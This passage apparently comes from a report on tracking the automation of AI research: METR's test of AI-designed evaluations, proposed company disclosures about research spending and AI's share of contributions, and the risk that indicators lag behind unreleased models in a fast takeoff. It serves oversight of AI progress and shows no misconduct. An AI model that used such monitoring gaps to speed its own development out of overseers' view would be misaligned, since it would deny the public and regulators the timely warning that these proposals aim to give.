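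AI's ability to choose what to study should be measured separately. METR's test, in which staff judge evaluations that AI has designed, is a good example because the AI must decide what is worth measuring to design a useful evaluation. No model has yet designed one. If most designs were useful a year from now, the main argument for a long delay between automating engineering and automating research would be much weaker.

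Neither measure would show how strong the feedback loop is. To help outsiders assess this, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that do research. They also want to know what share of research contributions comes from AI and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. Burtsev would add how long an improvement takes to reach the next model and how much of it carries over. With such data from several generations of models, outsiders could estimate whether each improvement was leading to a larger or smaller one.

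All of these indicators can be out of date by the time the public sees them. Three of the unreleased models that METR examined at Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, so anyone relying on public models was months behind. In a fast takeoff, most of the change could happen within a few months. OpenAI supports a legal requirement for companies to track and publish such indicators, but a rule that covered only released models would miss the unreleased ones, which matter most.
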